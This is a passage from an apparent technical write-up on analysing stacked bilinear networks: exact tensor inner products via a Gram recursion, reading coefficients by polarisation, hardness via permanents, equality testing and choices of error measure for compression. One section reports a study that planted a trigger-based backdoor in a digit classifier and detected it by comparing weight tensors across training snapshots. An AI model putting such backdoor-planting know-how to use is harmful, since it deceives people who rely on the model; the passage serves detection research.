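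The converted network must produce the same logits as the original, apart from any scale factor deliberately left out. Random inputs test this better than real data. Two different polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a few random inputs will reveal an error. With images whose corner pixels are always black, a mistake in those pixels' weights would not change the logits. If the logits differ, comparing the networks layer by layer locates the error. The constant coordinate should equal 1 after every layer.

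A second test checks whether the original network is a polynomial. Along a straight line in input space, the output of a three-layer stack is a polynomial of degree at most 8 in the distance travelled. Nine points determine this polynomial, which must then predict the output at a tenth point to within rounding error. If it doesn't, the network still contains a normalisation or activation function that the analyst missed.

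Both tests need 64-bit arithmetic and a tolerance that grows with depth, since each quadratic layer roughly doubles the relative error of its input. Even 64-bit numbers overflow in deep stacks without normalisation. In a purely quadratic stack of twelve layers, doubling the first layer's weights in D multiplies the output by 2²⁰⁴⁸, while the largest 64-bit number is about 2¹⁰²⁴. The remedy is to rescale the vector to length one before each layer and keep its true size as a logarithm:

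```
log‖B(x)‖ = 2 log‖x‖ + log‖B(x/‖x‖)‖
```

If a layer's input includes a constant coordinate, the rescaling has to include it too, because the layer is purely quadratic only in the enlarged vector. The analyst also has to track any rescaling of the weights. If each layer's D is scaled to norm one and the logarithm of the removed factor is stored, that logarithm counts once for the last layer, twice for the one before it, four times for the one before that, and doubles again for each earlier layer.

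## What can be computed exactly without writing out the tensor

An analyst can compute norms and inner products of interaction tensors exactly and efficiently at any depth, using only the small stored matrices. A single coefficient takes little computation when its term contains few inputs, and the computation roughly doubles with each additional input. Testing whether two networks compute the same function takes only a few forward passes.

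### The Gram recursion

The inner product of two tensors of the same shape is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A tensor's inner product with itself is its squared Frobenius norm. Dividing the inner product of two networks' tensors by the product of their Frobenius norms gives a cosine between −1 and 1, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call tensor similarity.

The method uses the fact that the inner product of the outer product of u and v with the outer product of s and t is (u·s)(v·t). This holds whether u, v, s and t are vectors or large tensors. A bilinear layer multiplies linear combinations of its inputs, so the inner products between its outputs' coefficient tables can be computed from the inner products between its inputs' tables, without writing out the tables.

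Take two networks A and B with the same number of layers. Let G[k,m] be the inner product between the table of A's kth value and the table of B's mth value at the current level. This G is a Gram matrix, a small matrix of inner products. At the bottom, each value is a single input entry, so G starts as the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

```
LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ        RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ
LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ        RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ

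E  = ½ (LL * RR + LR * RL)

new G = D_A E D_Bᵀ
```

The entry LL[a,b] is the inner product between the left factor of A's product a and the left factor of B's product b. The term LL * RR matches left factors with left and right with right, while LR * RL matches left factors with right and right with left. Averaging the two terms gives the inner product after layer-wise symmetrisation. Only one of the two networks needs to be symmetrised, because a symmetric table has inner product zero with the antisymmetric part of any other table. The D matrices then combine products into outputs. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of G are the inner products of matching outputs, so their sum, the trace, is the inner product of the two full tensors.

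The update that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues print omits the factor of one half, although their formula for a symmetrised layer includes it. The omission doubles the inner product for every node of the tree, so with three layers and seven nodes the result is 128 times too large. Cosine similarity is still correct because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, but a norm computed from this inner product would be about 11 times too large.

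A similarity of 1 proves that the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. The converse holds for single layers but not for stacks. Layer-wise symmetrisation does not average across layers, so two stacks can compute the same function and still have a similarity below 1.

### A two-layer example

The earlier two-layer example computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), followed by z = (y₁ + y₂)(y₁ − y₂). To find the norm of its tensor, compare the network with itself. In the first layer, L has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), R has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and D is the identity. With G equal to the identity, the four products are

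```
LL = | 1  1 |    RR = |  1  −1 |    LR = RL = | 0  1 |
     | 1  2 |         | −1   2 |              | 1  0 |
```

Multiplying entry by entry and averaging gives

```
E = ½ ( |  1  −1 | + | 0  1 | ) = | ½  0 |
        | −1   4 |   | 1  0 |     | 0  2 |
```

Since D is the identity, this is also the new G. We can check this directly. The symmetric matrix of x₁x₂ has two entries of ½, so its squared norm is ½. The matrix of x₁² − x₂² has diagonal entries 1 and −1, so its squared norm is 2. The two matrices have inner product zero.

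The second layer has one product, with L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1). Now LL = RR = ½ + 2 = 2.5 and LR = RL = ½ − 2 = −1.5. Therefore

```
G = ½ (2.5² + 1.5²) = 4.25
```

The tensor has 16 entries and norm √4.25, or about 2.06, and the calculation used none of those entries.

### Cost and precision

Computing L_A G L_Bᵀ takes rh² multiplications for the first matrix product and r²h for the second. Each layer requires four such computations, plus a final step with D that takes as many multiplications as one of them. A layer therefore takes about 5(r²h + rh²) multiplications, which is 4.5 × 10¹⁰ for width 768 and hidden size 3,072, as in GPT-2 small. A GPU that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second needs about 5 milliseconds per layer, and the total time grows linearly with depth.

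Dooms and colleagues had already computed Gram matrices layer by layer in 2025 to decide which directions of a bond to keep. They stored each layer as a full h × h × h tensor, so their method takes on the order of h⁴ multiplications per layer. At width 768, that is about eight times as many as working with L, R and D directly, and each layer takes up 1.8 GB. They considered memory the main bottleneck for wide models, and using L, R and D removes that bottleneck because the full tensor is never stored.

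Inner products also give exact distances:

```
‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩
```

Three runs of the recursion therefore measure how far a compressed network's tensor is from the original. The subtraction loses precision when the two tensors are close. If they differ by one part in 10,000, the squared distance is only 10⁻⁸ of the squared norm, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Even 64-bit arithmetic cannot resolve relative differences between the tensors much below 10⁻⁸. The entries of G can also overflow, since each layer squares their scale. Dividing G by its norm after every layer and storing the logarithm of the norm prevents this, as it does for activations.

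Tensor similarity becomes very sensitive in deep networks. Suppose two purely quadratic stacks differ only in their first layer, and the Gram matrix between them after that layer is 0.99 times the one each has with itself. Every later layer squares this factor, so the similarity is 0.72 for six layers and about 10⁻⁹ for twelve. A small change near the input can therefore cause a low similarity in a deep network, and comparing the networks after each layer is more informative than the final number alone.

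### What tensor similarity detected

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on networks saved at many points during training. Their image classifier had one bilinear layer with width 128 and hidden size 256, trained on about 73,000 greyscale house-number digits. To create the black-diamond backdoor described earlier, they continued training with the diamond added to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and those images labelled 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

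To compare different measures, the team computed the average similarity between snapshots on the same side of the change and subtracted the average for snapshots on opposite sides. A larger difference means a clearer separation.

| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensors of the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
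| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison requires knowing the trigger in advance, but the comparison for the digit 9 does not, since an auditor can compute the similarity for each of the ten digits and look for the one that changed most. All these measures require an earlier snapshot known to be clean, and they can't distinguish a backdoor from any other change to how the network treats 9s.

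The team also used this architecture to study forgetting. They first trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit per stage until the training data included all ten. They followed this with a control stage on unchanged data, a stage without 9s, and a final stage with the 9s restored. The tensors for the digit 9 from stages that included 9s were nearly orthogonal to those from stages that did not. After the 9s were removed, the tensor again resembled the one from before the network was first trained on them. The control stage grouped with the other stages that included 9s, so restarting the training schedule did not by itself produce the effect. Comparisons of outputs and of raw weights showed much weaker patterns.

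In a more demanding version, the team trained a second network from a different random start and computed the change in its tensor from before to after it learned 9s. This change represents what the second network learned about the digit. The first network's similarity to this change fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they were restored. Comparing raw weights would work poorly here, because separately trained networks can store the same function in differently arranged weights.

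Modular addition was a test case where earlier work had already identified the algorithm. A network with one bilinear layer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Like the conventional networks in earlier studies, it first memorised the training pairs and much later began to answer the remaining pairs correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The trained network represents numbers by waves of a few frequencies. Tensor similarity distinguished the random start, the memorising phase and the final solution. It also kept changing after accuracy on the held-out pairs reached 100%, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

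The only model with more than one layer was the language model with two bilinear attention layers. It has 2.9 million parameters and trained for five hours on about 3.9 billion tokens. Comparisons of outputs and raw weights distinguished only the earliest of its 101 snapshots from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. The model's success at predicting common short word sequences also kept changing through most of training. The team did not identify which mechanism changed at each transition, and they acknowledge that their experiments give more support for using tensor similarity to detect changes than to explain them.

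Tensor similarity treats all input directions alike, although real data are not spread evenly across them. One version equals output similarity averaged over Gaussian inputs, so the team tested how closely it tracks output similarity on other inputs. They trained single-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. Across training snapshots, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the answer, so many weights had no effect on the task but still counted towards tensor similarity. Real images and text probably also have many input directions that are irrelevant to the task. The test was also small, and the networks were right at most about half the time on the six distributions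 symmetric about zero, because a purely quadratic layer can't tell x from −x.

These results show that comparing tensors is useful, but they provide little evidence about the recursion in deep networks. The image classifier has only 82,560 distinct coefficients as a function of its embedded input, few enough to write out. No published experiment has applied tensor similarity to a trained stack of many bilinear layers.

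### Reading a single coefficient

Inner products summarise the whole tensor. To find out how strongly the network relies on one particular combination of inputs, an analyst needs a single coefficient. Polarisation recovers it from the network's outputs. Let f be one output of a purely quadratic stack of degree n, let T be its fully symmetrised tensor, and let e[i] be the input with a 1 at entry i and zeros elsewhere. Then

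```
T[i₁,…,iₙ] = 1/(2ⁿ n!) · sum over all signs s₁,…,sₙ = ±1 of
             s₁⋯sₙ f(s₁e[i₁] + … + sₙe[iₙ])
```

*Infinite-Dimensional Lie Groups* (2026) proves the formula in this form. To see why it works, we can expand f into terms that each contain n signs. If a sign appears an even number of times in a term, including zero, the extra factor of that sign in front makes the count odd, so the contributions from +1 and −1 cancel. The surviving terms contain every sign an odd number of times, which must be exactly once since there are only n places. There are n! such terms, one for each ordering, and all equal T[i₁,…,iₙ].

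Reversing all the signs leaves each summand unchanged, so half the evaluations are enough. For the quadratic 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂², the formula reduces to (f(1, 1) − f(1, −1))/4 = (10 − 2)/4 = 2, which is the off-diagonal entry of the symmetric matrix. Multiplying an entry by the number of distinct orderings of its indices gives the ordinary coefficient, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 2 × 2 = 4.

In general, polarisation takes 2^(n−1) evaluations, and n doubles with every layer. The table gives the time for a network with width and hidden size 256 on a GPU that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second.

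| Layers | Degree | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 8 microseconds |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 milliseconds |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 billion | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 34,000 years |

The evaluations largely cancel, so rounding errors can be larger than a small coefficient. *Ryser, Glynn, and the discrete Fourier transform* (2026) describes how to avoid these errors in a closely related sum over integers by computing it modulo several primes and combining the remainders into the exact answer. The same approach works for a trained network because its stored weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two.

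When an input appears more than once in the term, fewer evaluations are needed. *A family of explicit Waring decompositions of a polynomial* (2023) gives a formula that uses at most

```
½ ( (a₁+1)(a₂+1)⋯ − (a₁−1)(a₂−1)⋯ )
```

evaluations for a term in which the inputs have powers a₁, a₂ and so on. For x₁²x₂² this is 4 instead of 8. In the two-layer example, where z = −x₁⁴ + 3x₁²x₂² − x₂⁴, the coefficient is

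```
½ (f(1,1) + f(1,−1)) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
```

The six entries of T that multiply x₁²x₂² therefore all equal ½. In the layered tensor, two of the corresponding entries are 1 and the other four are ¼. The function depends on these six entries only through their average, so polarisation can recover only that average.

For n different inputs, any formula that adds up weighted outputs needs at least 2^(n−1) evaluations. Such a formula is equivalent to writing the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ as a sum of nth powers of linear functions, with one power per evaluation. The smallest possible number of powers, called the Waring rank, is exactly 2^(n−1) for this product. *The Waring rank of the sum of pairwise coprime monomials* (Geramita, 2011) gives the rank of every monomial.

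A method that uses the weights can avoid this limit. *Approximating Multilinear Monomial Coefficients and Maximum Multilinear Monomials in Multivariate Polynomials* (Chen and Fu, 2010) gives a method that works upwards through the polynomial's operations. At each operation, it stores the coefficient for every subset of the n chosen inputs and discards terms with repeated inputs. In general this takes about 3ⁿ steps per operation. A purely quadratic stack is easier because each level needs subsets of only one size. With five layers, the largest level has about 600 million subsets of 16 inputs. With six layers, it has 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32 inputs, which is again too many to compute.

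### Why no general shortcut is expected

A stack of bilinear layers can multiply n linear functions together when n is a power of two. The first layer multiplies them in pairs, the second multiplies the pairs, and so on. Let M be the n × n matrix of the functions' coefficients. To get x₁x₂⋯xₙ from the product, one has to take a different input from every factor, so its coefficient is

```
per(M) = sum over all orderings p of  M[1,p(1)] M[2,p(2)] ⋯ M[n,p(n)]
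```

This sum is the permanent of M. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant has the same terms with some signs reversed, which lets elimination compute it in about n³ steps. No comparable method is known for the permanent. *Monomials in arithmetic circuits* (Fournier, Malod and Mengel, 2011) credits Valiant with the observation that the coefficient is a permanent. Any general method for reading coefficients from bilinear networks would therefore compute permanents.

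For decades, the fastest general methods for the permanent took about 2ⁿn operations. One of them, Glynn's formula, is polarisation applied to this product. *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (Curticapean, November 2026) gave the first method for arbitrary matrices with a base below 2, running in (2 − 10⁻⁴⁰)ⁿ time up to polynomial factors. A computer-checked proof gives a better bound of 2^(0.999994n) for integer matrices. Six layers reach degree 64, where even this would save less than 0.03%.

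In the same month, Anthropic released a proof that any fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must grow in length faster than every polynomial in n, and OpenAI released another proof later the same day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the stronger of the two lower bounds grows like the exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The proofs therefore leave open whether the number of steps must be exponential. Curticapean points out that recent subexponential algorithms for counting the solutions of logical formulas do not yet speed up permanents of dense matrices, because the known translation produces too many variables, but that nobody has ruled out a more efficient translation.

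Asking for less than a coefficient's exact value doesn't make the problem much easier. Fournier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coefficient is zero is as hard as checking a proposed value for a permanent. Counting the non-zero coefficients is harder still, so an analyst cannot in general measure exactly how sparse the polynomial is.

Randomised algorithms can approximate the permanent in polynomial time in the special case where all entries of the matrix are non-negative. *Faster FPRAS for the Permanent via Restricted Poincaré Inequalities and Coupled Flows* (Chen, Vigoda and Yang, 2026) reduced the time for matrices of zeros and ones to about n⁶. Trained weights have both signs, so this case does not cover them. Chen and Fu also show that for products of quadratic polynomials, which bilinear stacks can compute, no polynomial-time method can approximate a coefficient within any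 factor unless P = NP.

These results all concern worst cases. A trained network may have structure that makes its coefficients easier to compute, and a network with only a few important input directions has few coefficients.

### Terms of low degree

The limit at six layers applies to terms that multiply 64 different inputs. Terms with few different inputs need far fewer evaluations. In a network with a constant coordinate, a term such as x₁x₂ appears in the enlarged tensor as x₁x₂ times many copies of the constant. By the formula for repeated inputs, a term with k different inputs takes at most 2^(k−1)(n − k + 1) evaluations. With six layers, this is 126 evaluations for two inputs and 7,296 for eight. The evaluations set the constant coordinate to values other than 1, so they require the converted network, in which the constant is an ordinary input. *Conserved quantities of discretizations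 by polarization* (2026) uses the same method to polarise polynomials with terms of mixed degree.

Differentiating at zero gives all the lowest-degree coefficients together. The output at x = 0 is the constant term, the first derivatives there are the linear coefficients, and the second derivatives give the quadratic ones. Standard automatic differentiation computes every linear coefficient of one output in a single backward pass. An analyst can also carry the values c and the matrix of first derivatives J upwards through the layers:

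```
new c = D((Lc) * (Rc))
new J = D(diag(Lc) R J + diag(Rc) L J)
```

The matrix diag(v) has v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Black Box Absolute Reconstruction for Sums of Powers of Linear Forms* (2021) shows how to obtain a derivative from the outputs alone by varying one input, fitting a polynomial to the results and differentiating it. This takes about as many evaluations as the polynomial's degree.

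The method is useless for a purely quadratic stack, where every derivative below order n is zero. With residual connections it is very informative. If the layers compute x + B₁(x) and then y + B₂(y) without biases, the result is

```
x + B₁(x) + B₂(x) + terms of degree 3 and 4
```

The quadratic part of a residual stack is the sum of its layers' quadratic maps, however many layers it has. The quadratic coefficients of a twelve-layer stack of width 768 therefore take up 0.9 GB in total, the same as for a single layer.

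These terms dominate for inputs near zero, but higher-degree terms may dominate on real data. This is easy to test for a particular input x. The network's output at tx is a polynomial in t, and its coefficient of tᵏ is the total contribution of all degree-k terms at x. Evaluating the network at n + 1 values of t determines all of these coefficients. For high degrees, complex values of t spaced evenly around the unit circle keep rounding errors small.

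### Testing whether two networks are equal

Tensor similarity cannot always confirm that two stacks are equal, and a deep stack has far too many coefficients to compare one by one. Comparing the stacks' outputs on random inputs gives an almost certain answer and takes only a few forward passes.

The earlier check of a converted network relied on the fact that two different polynomials disagree at almost every point. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that they agree at a random point. If a polynomial of degree at most n is not identically zero, and one draws each input entry independently and uniformly from a set of N numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most n/N. In one variable, this follows from the fact that a polynomial of degree n has at most n roots. To compare two networks, one applies the lemma to their difference.

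In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a tiny disagreement may be rounding error. Exact arithmetic modulo a prime avoids this problem. With a prime near 2⁶¹ and six layers, a single random input fails to detect a difference with probability at most 64/2⁶¹, or less than one in 10¹⁶. For twelve layers the bound is still below one in 10¹⁴. The test would also miss a difference if the prime divided all of its coefficients, but choosing the prime at random from a large range makes this unlikely. Fournier and colleagues use random primes for the same purpose when testing single coefficients.

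The networks must be in their converted form, with no input-dependent division. If the conversion left out a common scale factor, the analyst can test whether the outputs are proportional by checking whether f(x)g(y) = f(y)g(x) at two random inputs x and y. This is again a polynomial identity, with twice the degree.

The test detects any change, including a backdoor with an unknown trigger. But it can't distinguish a backdoor from a change in the last digit of one weight, and every truncated network fails it.

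## Choosing what counts as error

A compressed network never equals the original, so an analyst needs to measure how far apart the two are. The most convenient measure is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their interaction tensors, because the Gram recursion computes it exactly at any depth. However, this norm doesn't measure the error in the output, and can be large even when two networks agree on every input or small when they disagree badly on a particular one.

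### One function, two tensors

Take two networks with two layers each:

```
f = (x₁²)(x₂²)        g = (x₁x₂)²
```

Both f and g compute x₁²x₂². The first layer of f squares each input and the second multiplies the squares. In g, the first layer multiplies the inputs and the second squares the product.

Their tensors have four input indices. The first two belong to one copy of the first layer and the last two to the other. Layer-wise symmetrisation averages over swaps within each pair and over swapping the two pairs, but it never moves a single index from one pair to the other. The two tensors therefore have no non-zero entry in common:

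| Positions | f | g | Fully symmetrised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1122, 2211 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1212, 1221, 2112, 2121 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Squared norm | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The layer-wise tensors of f and g are orthogonal, so their tensor similarity is 0 even though f and g are the same function. A network that computes f − g outputs zero for every input, yet its layer-wise tensor has a squared norm of 3/4. Full symmetrisation averages over all 24 orderings of the indices and gives f and g the same tensor.

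Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that proportional functions always score 1 under full symmetrisation. For deep networks they use only the layer-wise version, because full symmetrisation would destroy the tree structure and require the whole tensor. A low score for two stacks therefore does not prove that their functions differ.

Full symmetrisation is an orthogonal projection, so it cannot increase the distance between two tensors. A small layer-wise distance therefore guarantees a small distance after full symmetrisation, though a large layer-wise distance may also become small. Relative errors are less safe, because the norm in the denominator may come largely from parts that have no effect. Full symmetrisation removes two thirds of the squared norm of f's tensor, so a relative error of 1% in the layer-wise norm can become 1.7% once the tensors are fully symmetrised. In a network whose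 terms mostly cancel, the relative error can grow by an arbitrarily large factor.

### How much of the tensor is redundant

Let d be the number of inputs, now including the constant. A layer-wise symmetrised tensor for two layers is a symmetric table indexed by pairs of inputs, and there are N = d(d+1)/2 unordered pairs. The table thus has N(N+1)/2 independent entries per output. The polynomial has only C(d+3, 4) coefficients, and the difference is

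```
d²(d² − 1)/12
```

With two inputs there is one redundant dimension, and the tensor of f − g spans it. With 256 inputs and a constant, d = 257, and about two thirds of the dimensions are redundant (363,533,696 of 549,577,281).

The share of layer-wise dimensions that have no effect on the function grows quickly with depth. Three layers have eight input indices, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but swaps within the seven nodes of the tree produce only 2⁷ = 128 of these orderings. At d = 257, the share is more than 99.6%.

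These figures describe the space that contains the tensors, and a trained network reaches only a tiny part of it. The dimension count does not measure how much of a real network's norm is redundant.

### What the Frobenius norm averages over

The squared Frobenius norm of a single matrix W is the mean of ‖Wx‖² when the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014) used this fact to justify compressing image models with a norm based on the statistics of real inputs instead.

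The same fact extends to tensors, with one important change. If T has n input indices, then

```
‖T‖² = mean of T(x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾)²
```

where each x⁽ⁱ⁾ is a separate, independent draw. Squaring the output produces products of two entries from each draw, and such a product averages to 1 if the entries are the same and 0 if they differ. Only the squared entries of T remain.

In a network, however, every copy of the input is the same x. The tensor of x₁² has squared norm 1, but the mean of (x₁²)² over Gaussian inputs is 3. For x₁x₂, the squared norm is 1/2 and the mean square is 1. The mean square is therefore 3 times the squared norm for x₁² but 2 times for x₁x₂, so no single rescaling makes the two measures agree.

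Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* that no distribution of real inputs reproduces the Frobenius inner product from degree 2 onwards. Two input variables are enough to show why. The tensors of x₁² and x₂² are orthogonal, so the mean of x₁²x₂² would have to be zero. But this is also the mean square of x₁x₂, which would have to be positive because the tensor of x₁x₂ is nonzero.

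Complex inputs avoid the conflict, because the mean square of x₁x₂ then involves absolute values and the inner product of x₁² and x₂² does not. If the entries of z are independent standard complex Gaussians, then

```
mean of |f(z)|² = n! · ‖fully symmetrised tensor of f‖²
```

For x₁²x₂² the mean is 4, and dividing by 24 gives the 1/6 in the table above. An analyst can therefore estimate the fully symmetrised distance between two networks by running both on random complex inputs, without writing out either tensor. For an error of the form (w·x)⁸, about five million inputs give the squared distance to within 5%. Deeper networks need far more, because a few extreme inputs dominate the average.

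### The Gaussian formula

One can also calculate the mean product of two outputs for a single real Gaussian input. For quadratic forms with symmetric matrices S and T, Arjevani and colleagues give

```
mean of (xᵀSx)(xᵀTx) = 2 tr(ST) + tr(S) tr(T)
```

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is twice the Frobenius inner product. The second appears because the input is shared. For the earlier example 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂², the squared Frobenius norm is 26 and the trace is 6, so the mean squared output is 52 + 36 = 88.

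At higher degrees, partial traces take the place of the trace. A partial trace τ sets two indices of a tensor equal and sums over them, which lowers the order by two. If F and G are the fully symmetrised tensors of two networks of degree n, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive

```
mean of f(x)g(x) = sum over m of  c[n,m] ⟨τᵐF, τᵐG⟩

c[n,m] = ( C(n,2m) (2m−1)!! )² (n−2m)!
```

Here (2m−1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2m − 1, and equals 1 for m = 0. The formula follows from Isserlis' theorem, by which the mean of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all ways of pairing them. The coefficient counts the pairings in which m pairs lie within F, m lie within G, and the remaining n − 2m indices of F pair with those of G.

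For three layers, n = 8 and the coefficients are

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c[8,m] | 40,320 | 564,480 | 1,058,400 | 352,800 | 11,025 |

A product of eight different inputs has no repeated index, so all its partial traces are zero. If its tensor has norm 1, its mean squared output is 40,320. For an eighth power such as x₁⁸, every partial trace has norm 1, and the mean squared output is the sum of all five coefficients, 2,027,025. Two errors with the same Frobenius norm can therefore differ by a factor of 50 in mean squared output.

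Even this average is a poor guide to an ordinary input. Most of the mean square of x₁⁸ comes from inputs where x₁ is near 4 or −4, and only about one Gaussian draw in 16,000 lies beyond those values. Estimating this mean square to within 5% takes about 19 million samples. Running that many still takes little compute for three layers of width 256, but the 64th power that six layers can produce requires more than 10³⁸ samples.

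The Gram recursion does not work for the Gaussian inner product of stacked layers. It matches each branch of one tree with a branch of the other, while the Gaussian formula also pairs indices from distant branches of the same tree. For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore have an exact recursion only for the layer-wise inner product.

### The constant is not Gaussian

The formula assumes that every input entry is Gaussian, which is false for the constant appended to the input. For example, a three-layer network can output 1 for every input by computing the eighth power of the constant. Its mean squared output is 1, but the formula gives 2,027,025. In the correct calculation, each index either takes the constant's value or pairs with another index.

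The Frobenius norm does not have this problem, because its interpretation requires only that the inputs be uncorrelated and each have a mean square of 1. The constant input meets both conditions when the other inputs have mean zero. However, the norm gives low-degree terms much more weight than high-degree ones. In a fully symmetrised tensor of degree 8, a constant output c contributes c² to the squared norm. A linear term cx₁ is spread over eight entries of c/8 and contributes c²/8. A product of eight different inputs with coefficient c contributes c²/40,320. With Gaussian inputs, all three terms have a mean squared output of c².

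In trained networks, how a measure treats the constant can strongly affect which parts of the network appear important. In the three-layer house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues, interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices, after they rewrote the network in its most compact coordinates.

### Different measures keep different parts

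The choice of measure also changes the best approximation. Under the Frobenius norm, the best symmetric matrix of rank r keeps the r eigenvalues of largest magnitude and leaves them unchanged. Arjevani and colleagues show that under the Gaussian measure, each kept eigenvalue moves by

```
(sum of the discarded eigenvalues) / (r + 2)
```

The example 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂² has eigenvalues 5 and 1. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the eigenvalue 5 and has a mean squared error of 3. Raising the kept eigenvalue to 5⅓ reduces the error to 2⅔, because the larger term makes up for some of the average output lost with the discarded term.

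Akbari and Jamshidi (2026), in *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks*, approximate x₁² + x₂² + x₃² on the unit sphere, where it always equals 1. The best approximation with two non-negative eigenvalues sets both to 5/4 and has a mean squared error of 1/6. The Frobenius choice sets both to 1 and has an error of 1/5.

These improvements are modest, but the choice of error measure can also change which direction to keep. Suppose the eigenvalues are −3, 2.9 and 2.8, and we can keep only one. Under the Frobenius norm, the best choice is −3. But this discards 2.9 and 2.8, whose terms both raise the output, and the mean squared error is 54 even after the correction. Keeping 2.9 instead discards −3 and 2.8, whose terms largely cancel on average, and the error is 34.

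Gaussian inputs are a convenient special case, and an error measure closer to real data can be much harder to minimise. Arjevani and colleagues prove that, for some other distributions with independent entries, the error of a rank-one approximation with d inputs can have (3ᵈ − 1)/2 critical points, where the error is locally flat. Under the Frobenius or Gaussian measure it has d. With five inputs, the counts are 121 and 5. They also trained small quadratic networks 1,000 times to imitate a fixed one. Gaussian inputs led to 5 distinct final networks, while inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 led to 42.

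### A guarantee for every input

The Frobenius norm has one advantage over any average, which is that it limits the error on every input. An output of a purely quadratic stack is the inner product of its tensor with n copies of x, and the tensor formed by those copies has norm ‖x‖ⁿ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

```
|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖F − G‖ · ‖x‖ⁿ
```

The vector x includes the constant if there is one. The bound holds for both layer-wise and fully symmetrised tensors, and for a backdoor's trigger as well as ordinary data.

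The factor ‖x‖ⁿ can be enormous. An input with 256 entries of size 1 has length 16, and 16⁸ is about 4.3 billion. Scaling all inputs to length 1 removes this factor, but the bound is still very loose for most inputs. Suppose the error tensor has degree 8, norm 1 and no partial traces, in 256 dimensions. Its mean squared output over Gaussian inputs is 40,320. To convert this to inputs of length 1, we divide by the mean of ‖x‖¹⁶:

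```
256 · 258 · 260 · … · 270 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹
```

The typical output is the square root of the quotient, about 4 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the bound allows 1.

The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the error. If the error is (w·x)⁸ for a unit vector w, its tensor has norm 1 and its output at x = w is 1. A product of eight different input coordinates, scaled so that its tensor also has norm 1, reaches at most 0.05 when x has length 1. Finding the error's true maximum would give a tighter guarantee, but even approximating the maximum of a polynomial over the unit sphere is NP-hard in general from degree 4 onwards, so no efficient method is expected to work for every network.

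Real inputs also don't point in random directions. A network learns weights that respond to its data, and its errors may point the same way. If the data and the error both lie in the same 14 dimensions, the typical output in the example rises from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.001. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of how a compressed network will perform, and is most useful when an analyst needs protection against every possible input and can keep the error very small.

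### Bringing in the data

The simplest way to use data is to replace the uncorrelated inputs behind the Frobenius norm with inputs that have the data's correlations. Let C be the matrix of products xᵢxⱼ averaged over the data, where x includes the constant. Starting the Gram recursion from C instead of the identity gives the mean squared output when each copy of the input is drawn independently from the data. The result is exact at any depth and requires only C, which has 257² = 66,049 entries for 256 inputs and a constant. Compressing under this measure means multiplying the first layer's L and R by the square root of C, compressing the network, and then undoing the multiplication.

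This weighting works well for linear layers. In *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalle, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compressed standard image classifiers without retraining them. They estimated the correlations at each layer from 50,000 images. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | Reduction in parameters | Frobenius | Data-weighted |
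|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.4 times | 58.9% | 66.8% |
| ResNet18 | 1.77 times | 30.2% | 63.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.24 times | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.51 times | 23.6% | 52.2% |

Other ways of using data did not give the same benefit. At the stronger compression, ResNet18 had 4.2% accuracy when each parameter was weighted by its estimated effect on the loss, and 31.2% when each output channel was weighted by its average activity. The correlations also transferred between datasets. Even correlations measured on photographs of aircraft gave better results on ImageNet than the Frobenius norm did.

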